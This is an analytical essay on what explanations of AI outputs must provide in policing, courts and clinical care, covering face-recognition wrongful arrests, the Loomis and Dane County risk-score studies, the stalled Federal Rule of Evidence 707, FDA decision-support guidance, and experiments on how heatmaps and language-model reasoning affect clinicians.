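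TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports a similar case, in which US marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. According to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026), her complaint alleges that the police treated a face match as enough for an arrest, without any corroborating evidence.

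The standard explanation for an image model is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the output. In the Kentucky case, a heatmap might have shown the detective that the match depended mainly on the eyes and the beard. The detective would have learned little from this about whether another man could have the same eyes and beard. Heatmaps also vary with the method used to make them. Zocholl and colleagues show four very different heatmaps for the same image and output.

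It helps an investigator to know how often a face recognition search returns the wrong person. In an invented example, the software searches 5 million photographs and wrongly matches one stranger in a million, so it returns an average of five strangers per search. If the offender's photograph is in the database half the time, and the software always finds it when it is there, 100 searches will return about 500 strangers and 50 offenders. Even with such a low error rate, only about one candidate in 11 is the right person.

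The detective should also have considered the other candidates. According to Uniting Now's *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (2026), a newsletter account of the case, the software matched the image to an old police photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to the Facebook profile of a different man. The lawsuit reportedly does not explain why the detective chose Osorio. If the account is accurate, the search result gave the detective reason to doubt the match, and a screen showing the two men side by side would have made that hard to miss.

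A detective or witness who compares the photographs and also sees a resemblance adds little, because the software selects people for their resemblance to the suspect. Corroboration has to come from something the software did not use, such as phone records, a fingerprint on the cheque, or proof of where Osorio was that day. The most useful line beside the match might have been "Osorio lives in Nebraska. Nobody has checked whether he was in Kentucky on 30 August."

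Zocholl and colleagues argue that explanations are most useful when a match is false, because an innocent person needs to find out why the police stopped him, whereas a fugitive already knows. They infer that more accurate systems reduce the need for explanations. That may be true of the total benefit of explanations, but the officer does not know in advance which matches are false. As errors become rarer, officers will also have less practice at spotting them.

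### Rules that treat a match as a lead

Florence police policy already prohibited what Osorio alleges, because it allowed officers to use a face match only as an investigative lead, not to establish anyone's identity. ID Tech also reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. In Europe, Article 14 of the AI Act will generally require two competent people to separately verify an identification based on a face match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may exempt the police where this would be disproportionate. This duty also begins in December 2027.

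A written policy did not protect Osorio, and training may determine whether such policies work. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, describes a Nevada case that raises this question, and also asks how far police may rely on a match from a private security system. Officials other than the officer can also fail. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, concludes that the justice system let an innocent man down at nearly every step. The rule that a match is only a lead has no effect if officials at each step assume that someone earlier has checked it.

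A rule that a match is not enough for an arrest can also backfire, because it gives an officer a reason to leave the match out of the paperwork and write only that he "identified" the suspect. In the Kentucky case, the judge saw "good reason" to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he had settled on Osorio. So officers should also be required to disclose a match whenever it led them to the suspect.

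### What belongs in the file

To give a full picture, the officer has to know where the lead came from. For a face match, the file should include the original image, any edited version, and the full list of candidates with their scores. It should also name the database, the software version, and the person who chose among the candidates. If a shop's security company ran the search, the officer needs the same details from the company. The Dutch police already do part of this for a model that sorts their records by relevance. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, they record which model made each prediction. The model also comes with explanations, and staff can switch off its suggestions.

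The file should also contain the innocent reading of the evidence and what the officer did to test it. For a face match, it should list the other candidates and note the possibility that the offender is not in the database. For the benefits claim, it should note that the two deposits in May might be a friend repaying a loan. The investigator can check this without alerting the claimant by looking in the bank records for an earlier payment to the same friend. He should write down the result either way, because a defence lawyer will want to know whether he looked.

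The defence also needs to see this material early enough to use it. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and a second candidate who resembles the man on the bank's camera could well qualify. A defendant who does not know about the match cannot question whether a court may admit it as evidence or look for the reason the software went wrong. Telling him only that police used face recognition would not help him much. He needs the image, because a blurred or badly lit photograph may be his best argument.

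Police have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. A suspect who learns of an inquiry may destroy evidence, and offenders who know what triggers a fraud model can avoid triggering it. Secrecy restrictions also applied to Nowack and colleagues, who could not record their interviews and whose paper does not name the type of crime the tool is for. But the risk to evidence usually stops justifying secrecy once police arrest or charge the suspect. The risk of evasion is a much better reason to withhold a tool's general workings, such as its thresholds, than to withhold the results of one search.

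A supplier's trade secrets raise a similar problem. A judge could decide how much the defendant may see, as in the EU Court of Justice's ruling on credit scores. If the supplier will not show the details even to the judge, the officer should have to justify the arrest without the match. He could do so if the fingerprint on the cheque belonged to the suspect, but if he had only the match, he had no good reason to make the arrest.

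## What must a judge be able to say about an AI system's output?

A judge who hears the case of someone arrested on a face match has to give reasons too. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires courts to state their reasons, at least on the arguments that could decide the case. What a judge must be able to say about an AI system depends on how it entered the case. The judge may have used it, for instance by consulting its risk score or drafting a ruling with it. A party may want to offer its output as evidence. Or the judge may be reviewing the decision of an official who relied on it, as a tribunal would with the caseworker's suspension letter.

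### A risk score with warnings attached

The best-known ruling on a judge's own use of such a tool comes from Wisconsin. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the scores, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the tool calculated the scores, because the manufacturer treated its weights as a trade secret.

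In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could at least check the answers and criminal records that went into the scores. But it also set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must also carry written warnings:

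- the manufacturer has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

These warnings are the same on every report. A judge can learn from them to be careful, but not how far to discount a score or whether this defendant's score is doubtful. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers.

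The demand for independent reasons is stricter but hard to enforce. When Loomis challenged his sentence, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. That may have been true, but nobody could check it, and the judge himself could not be sure.

### What changed when judges saw a score

An experiment can show things about a risk score that a single judge cannot know. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the design of the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, which Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and others ran in Dane County, also in Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge had to decide whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scored the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new offence, each out of six, and gave a yes-or-no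 flag for violence. A separate set of rules turned these into a recommendation. A court employee numbered the cases as they came in, and judges saw the PSA only in the even-numbered ones.

The PSA is much easier to explain than COMPAS. It adds up points for nine factors, so a judge could work out a score by hand, and showing that addition is a faithful explanation of the score.

In a trial of 1,891 cases, judges agreed with the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) 5.6 percentage points more often when they could see it (standard error 2.0), according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in their review, *Man and Machine*, that judges who saw the PSA followed it about 70 per cent of the time, but that their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen it. Closer agreement with the PSA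 was unlikely to help much, because its own recommendations were worse than the judges' unaided decisions. This was partly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not go on to reoffend.

The 5.6-point estimate also shows the weakness in *Loomis*. If it is right, seeing the PSA changed the decision in at least one case in 18. In each of those cases the judge could probably have cited the charge, the criminal record or the defendant's ties to the community, and those reasons would have looked independent of the score.

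One county's judges are a narrow basis for general conclusions. The same judges also handled cases with and without the PSA, so what they learned from it in one case may have affected their decisions in cases without it, which would make its influence look smaller than it was. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases can affect estimates of that influence.

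*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial, in Utah, and sets out a method for comparing the judge alone, the PSA alone and the judge with the PSA. It also proposes a triage score, which takes into account what would happen under each of the judge's options, whereas an ordinary risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court if released. The triage score is closer to what the judge has to decide, because cash bail achieves little if it wouldn't change whether the defendant turns up.

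Judges do not seem to defer to these tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found frequent overrides in several studies, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Some overrides were good. In a study of 62 bail judges, a minority did better than the algorithm, and they were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct.

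That last finding suggests a more useful explanation than a list of the tool's nine factors. A judge about to set bail because the defendant lives in another state would benefit from reading, "In this county, people with out-of-state addresses miss court about as often as others" (if local data bear that out). This would address the judge's reasoning rather than the model's, and give the defence lawyer something to argue from. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of explanation, and 62 judges are too few to show which habits need correcting.

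### Text that a judge signs

Language models affect the ruling itself. A German court has begun using AI to prepare template text for judgments on airline passengers' claims, according to Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems*. The risk is higher when the text includes legal research. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, reports that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an entire opinion in July 2025 because it contained invented quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings. Neals later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT for research. The intern was the operator, but Neals, whose name was on the opinion, was the accountable decision-maker.

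A judge who adopts a draft has to be able to defend every sentence in it without mentioning the software. To do that, Neals needed a link from each quotation to the ruling it supposedly came from, and time to open the links. An explanation of how ChatGPT chose its words would not have helped him.

Asking a model which side should win is riskier still. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis tested whether a language model acting as judge can "be talked into a verdict", and found that it can, "sometimes to a striking degree", according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). If a judge consulted such a model, it might favour whichever side had the better lawyer and give fluent reasons for doing so.

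European court procedure generally does not specify whether judges must disclose their use of AI. Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2026) warn that opaque tools can make it harder for people to contest evidence and points of law, and compare possible remedies in the EU, Brazil and China in *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function*. Disclosure matters most when a tool contributes an argument or precedent that neither side raised, because the losing side never had a chance to answer it. The judge should then put the point to both sides before ruling.

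### A machine's conclusion as evidence

At a trial, the party that offers the evidence has to do most of the explaining. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires expert witnesses in American courts to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI system they use. The rules leave a gap for other witnesses. According to an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

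The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. Its original version would have applied the standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains why the committee rewrote it. Most commentators found "machine-generated" too broad, and they disagreed about whether AI output should ever reach a jury without an expert to support it. Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

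Under the revised draft, the party would have to show that the output:

1. will help the jury or judge who decides the facts;
2. is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A party offering an AI system's output as evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice. A court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances.

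The draft's explanatory note lists what a court would usually consider. If prosecutors wanted to tell a jury that software had matched a defendant to a blurred image from a bank's camera, the court would ask whether anyone had tested the software on images of that quality. Tests on passport photographs would count for little. The court would also ask whether the training data represented people like the defendant and whether the system kept enough records to reproduce the match. It would ask, too, whether independent evaluators had access to the system and whether the defence had learned enough about how and why it works.

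Under the draft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the party has not shown its method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by calling an expert to describe how the developers trained the system and to show that it has a low error rate. Accepting good test results in place of an explanation seems reasonable for software that does the same narrow task thousands of times. Test results help less when the defendant's case is unusual, for example because he has a brother who looks like him. A low average error rate gives the jury no information about the brother, but the full list of candidates might include him.

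Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first version, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 it decided to recommend no action for now. The revised draft would need a new round of public comment and could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

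Even if the judiciary adopted Rule 707, it would not apply to many of the decisions where AI output matters most. The federal evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, do not govern sentencing, bail hearings or applications for arrest warrants. A prosecutor might have to call an expert before a jury could hear about a face match that a detective had already used to get the defendant arrested.

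### Reasons composed after the decision

A court that reviews an official's decision usually wants the reasons the official had at the time. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. English courts are also wary of reasons given after the decision. In *Ermakov* (1995), a council had refused to house a homeless man, and a housing officer later gave the court a different reason from the one in the decision letter. The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on the new reason.

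Several considerations support this. The law gave the decision to the official, so a reason that her lawyer thought of later is not the decision the law called for. People who compose reasons during a lawsuit know which ones would win, and even an honest official may misremember. The affected person has prepared an appeal against the reasons in the letter and would have to start again. And an official who can supply reasons later has less need to think of good ones before she signs. (Some tribunals decide the whole claim afresh and can accept new reasons, so the objection is weaker there.)

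The Supreme Court left officials two options in a 2020 case about the attempt to end DACA, a programme that protects some immigrants from deportation. An agency may explain its original reasoning more fully or make a new decision for new reasons. In the benefits case, the caseworker could tell the tribunal in January what she meant by a brief note she wrote in June. If the office has since found a better ground for suspending payment, it should issue a new decision, which the claimant can contest.

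Courts are troubled by explanations produced after a decision. LIME, SHAP and similar methods produce theirs after the model's score, which may still be before the decision. An attribution list calculated before the caseworker signs can inform her decision. If the office calculates it only for the appeal, it cannot have been among her reasons, but it may still be good evidence about the model, much as a laboratory can test a stored blood sample months later. A tribunal therefore has to know when the office produced each document, and from which version of the model.

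| What the office shows the tribunal in January | What it can help to establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker's note from June | The reasons she recorded when she signed | Whether the score influenced her more than she realised |
| An attribution list saved in June, before she signed | What drove the score, and what she could have read | That she read it |
| A new list calculated from the archived June model | What drove the score | Anything about her reasons |
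| A new list calculated from the updated model | How the claim would score now | Why it scored 0.82 in June |
| A chatbot's paragraph written for the appeal | What could be said for the decision | The cause of the score or her reasons |

The third row needs a safeguard because by January the office knows what it would like to prove, and it can choose among methods that give different results. LIME can even give different results from one run to the next. If the tribunal suspects that an outdated address entry caused the suspension, the office could try several methods and submit the list in which the address ranks lowest. The office should choose the method in advance and save the result together with the score.

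The paragraph in the last row is the closest to what the courts distrust. It might happen to be accurate, but its only connection to the June decision is that someone asked for a defence of that decision.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that the record American courts already review should include a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system an agency uses. The dossier would document the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would then base their deference on whether the agency had audited its systems against set standards, rather than on its expertise. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo argues that one evaluation could serve for many decisions.

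The dossier would solve the problem of the missing June model only if the agency kept a working copy of the model as well as a description. An audit also covers only the system as a whole, so a fraud model could pass every test and still have scored this claimant on an address entry four months out of date. The tribunal would need the dossier to judge how reliable such scores are, and the claim's own file to see whether the caseworker checked the entry. If she did not, a good audit should not be enough to uphold her decision, because the *Tameside* duty to make reasonable inquiries would still apply to her.

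### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Explanations may also affect whether a decision gets reviewed. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the judge had used AI. One group learned how the AI worked in general, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the general explanation and to 4.33 with the specific one.

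The researchers see this as a benefit. Most of the effect on trust came from people's sense that the court had respected them, and a court should show respect to people who lose. Unnecessary appeals are also expensive, including for the people who bring them. Even with an explanation, the average participant leaned slightly towards appealing.

But it is worrying that the general explanation reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one, because it contained nothing about the participant's own case and so could not have shown whether the ruling was right. The participants were also only imagining a loss. The press release reports no comparison between correct and mistaken rulings, and without one we cannot tell whether the explanations discouraged the right people from appealing.

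Legal experts may be harder to reassure. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed people who work on AI and law several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and contrasting cases with different outcomes. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any single method complied with the GDPR. How well an explanation seemed to comply depended closely on whether it would let people exercise their rights. The experts knew what a challenge to a decision requires and did not find it in the explanations, though the group was very small and hand-picked, and it saw different material from the Dublin participants.

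A fall in appeals can be good or bad. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. The appeal court hears 50 cases and, if it always gets them right, corrects 10 mistakes. If the first court then adds an explanation that merely reassures people, and the appeal rate falls to 40 per cent in both groups, the appeal court hears 40 cases and corrects only 8 mistakes. A more informative explanation might instead raise the rate to 60 per cent among those who lost wrongly and lower it to 30 per cent among the rest. The appeal court would then hear only 36 cases but correct 12 mistakes.

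A court can tell which kind of explanation it has from the success rate of appeals, which stays at 20 per cent with the reassuring explanation and rises to 33 per cent with the informative one. It cannot tell from the number of appeals, because both explanations reduce it.

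## What do clinicians need, and do explanations protect their patients?

Doctors and nurses who use AI have to catch its mistakes before they act, because a wrong dose of insulin can harm a patient the same night. They usually also answer for the result to the patient, an employer or a professional regulator, and sometimes to a court. Under one American rule, a software company's obligations depend on whether the clinician can check the software's reasoning.

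### Software that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much medical software. In 2016 Congress exempted programs that advise clinicians if they meet four conditions. The software may not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results. It must support a clinician's decision, which the FDA takes to mean that it may not dictate the decision. And it must enable the clinician to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

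The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued in January, explains how a developer can meet the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that the developer:

- state what the software is for, which clinicians should use it and for which patients;
- identify the medical information it needs;
- describe in plain language how the developer built and tested it, including the data and the results;
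- show the relevant facts about each patient, and anything missing or unexpected in the data.

The FDA expects even complex or proprietary software to present the most useful information first and make further detail available, although a company may meet the condition in some other way.

One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that reads a woman's medical records and suggests what to do after her annual mammogram. It fails the fourth condition because the doctor cannot see what it took from the records, whether the training patients resembled this patient, or which variables most influenced the suggestion. The developer can still sell the program, but the FDA will regulate it as a device. A good explanation therefore replaces some of the FDA's scrutiny.

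The FDA does not accept this exchange for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device however well its output is explained. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless the prediction is for the next 24 hours.

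The line between those two cases is unclear. The law firm Covington points out in its commentary, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation for the agency, Faruq and Deoras classify software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, but they do not say how far ahead it would have to predict to avoid that classification.

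For decisions that can wait, the exemption makes sense only if clinicians notice wrong recommendations when they can review the basis for them. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases".

### A biased model, with and without heatmaps

Between April 2022 and January 2023, researchers tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs had suddenly stopped working properly. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

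The clinicians assessed two cases unaided and were right 73.0 per cent of the time. In six other cases they saw a model's predictions, three of which were sound and three systematically biased. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps that explained the predictions.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
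| Sound predictions with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points, about a fifth of the loss. The interval is −2.7 to 7.2, so this gain may be due to chance. A real benefit of several points is possible, but the experiment is not good evidence for one.

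Suppose a model is biased towards predicting pneumonia when the patient is over 80. A heatmap would fail here because it can colour parts of the X-ray but cannot show the patient's age, which is the real reason for the prediction. If the colour falls on the lungs, the doctor sees what she would expect for any lung disease. She would learn more from a line such as "This model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80", but somebody would first have to discover the bias by testing the model on many patients.

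Taken at face value, the averages also show how often a model can be biased before clinicians are better off without it. With explanations, clinicians gained 4.4 points on sound predictions and lost 9.1 on biased ones, so they would break even if about one prediction in three were biased (4.4 ÷ 13.5). Without explanations, they would break even at about one in five (2.9 ÷ 14.2). Many tools are probably biased less often than that. But if the bias affects patients over 80, their diagnoses get worse while everyone else's improve, and the hospital's average hides the harm.

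### Explanations that clinicians like

Later research mostly confirms that clinicians appreciate explanations more than they benefit from them. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems that read medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 found an improvement. Only six directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two that they did harm, and one that they made no difference, while one had mixed results.

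The better studies were less encouraging about heatmaps. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31 per cent of the changes that explanations prompted were wrong. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps for real patients' chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. In a third, on breast cancer, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

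Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. One design presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and another presented similar past cases, which raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. Doctors would naturally want such explanations, since they already work by comparing possible diagnoses.

But the two studies had only 10 and 16 readers. The largest study in favour of such methods had 118 non-expert participants and measured understanding, trust and satisfaction.

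The evidence is weak overall. About two-thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 per cent of them as at high risk of bias. They also found almost no measurement of whether patients did better, so researchers know much less about how explanations affect patients than about how they affect clinicians' answers. Medical AI more broadly has the same gap. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025 and found only three with studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

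### Reasons in words

A language model can give reasons that a heatmap cannot. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

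Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the bare diagnosis. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it did not. One analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but another, limited to cases where the advice was equally good in every format, found no significant benefit.

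The ranked list did worst at preventing overreliance. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis between 63 and 80 per cent of the time. This casts doubt on the FDA's view that a list of options leaves more to the clinician's judgement than a single answer does. But the result comes from only a handful of cases and from GPT-4, which is far behind current models.

### Deliberately faulty reasons

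Treatment decisions have had less attention than diagnosis. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The model's explanations list the ten most important influences on the dose. These can be single factors, such as an earlier blood glucose reading, or effects that two factors have only in combination.

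Eight doctors set doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The researchers compared the doctors' answers with doses recommended by three specialists. The average error fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, though the last improvement may be due to chance. Only the junior doctors became significantly more accurate overall. Confidence rose in both groups, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49, even though the senior doctors had not become much more accurate.

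In ten further tests, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that factors appeared with the wrong effects, without telling the doctors. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. The measure of benefit combined accuracy and confidence, so part of the loss may come from doctors who reasonably became less confident after reading nonsensical explanations. But the doctors were evidently reading them, whereas the retailer's fraud analysts had done about as well with random explanations as with real ones.

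Junior doctors thus stood to benefit most from a good explanation and to be harmed most by a bad one. Seniority only partly protects against bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists wrong ratings for some mammograms. Accuracy on those mammograms fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

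He and colleagues improved their explanations in a way that carries a risk. After specialists reviewed early versions, engineers added penalties for explanations that contradicted medical knowledge, such as claims that a fall in blood glucose had raised the dose. Specialists judged 74.3 per cent of the resulting items fully correct, up from 52.5 per cent. The penalties did not change the model, though. If it did raise a dose because glucose had fallen, the doctor would need to know, and a more plausible explanation might hide it.

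### What jurors think of a doctor who disagrees

A doctor who notices a mistake still has to decide whether to overrule the software, and may worry about a lawsuit if the patient is then harmed. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a scenario about such a decision, and about 1,360 passed the comprehension checks. A hospital's AI tool recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg) for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with a higher rating meaning a lower risk of liability.

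In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

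| The AI's advice and the doctor's response | Dose the patient received | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

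(The journal prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to use the standard dose. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, the later experiment found no meaningful difference in ratings between doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it, while the earlier one found slightly better ratings for those who accepted it.

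The first and third rows describe doctors who gave the same standard dose with the same bad result. In 2020, Americans rated the doctor 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised something else. By 2023, the gap was 0.42. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the overall pattern held, but the penalty for disagreeing with the AI seems to have become much smaller. The two teams recruited through different survey companies, so part of that drop may reflect differences in who was surveyed rather than a change in attitudes.

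Both teams conclude that liability need not keep doctors from using AI. Their results are less reassuring for a doctor who thinks the AI is wrong. Tobia and colleagues point out that the risk of liability depends both on how likely harm is and on how a jury would judge the doctor afterwards. Suppose that following the standard advice would harm 10 patients in 100, and that a court would hold the doctor liable for 2 of them. Suppose also that overruling the advice would harm only 5, but that the court would hold the doctor liable for 3 of those. Overruling it would then protect more patients but expose the doctor to more legal risk. These figures are invented, since the experiments measured ratings and not verdicts. But juries do not hear about the patients an override saves, because those patients do not sue.

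### Could an explanation protect the doctor who overrules it?

Neither experiment varied whether the doctor had seen an explanation, so nobody knows how one would affect jurors. An explanation would probably help most if it gave the doctor a specific fact to write down. "This dose does not take account of this morning's kidney test" is a reason a jury can understand and an expert can check. The FDA's recommendation that software show missing data would therefore help the doctor decide whether to refuse the software's advice and defend a refusal later.

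Other explanations could strengthen the pressure to comply. Three fluent paragraphs in favour of the standard dose would make a doctor who refused it look reckless. A warning would also count against a doctor who read it and followed the advice anyway. Hospitals could reduce the pressure to comply by asking doctors for a brief reason when they follow the software's advice as well as when they reject it.

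*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health-care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate these devices. This argument is persuasive for a bias that shows up only across thousands of patients, since no doctor could find it at the bedside, but less so when the software clearly displayed that a test result was missing and the doctor did not look.

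### Reasons, or just the next step

An alert that tells a nurse to check on a patient raises fewer of these problems, because checking takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a treatment. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate.

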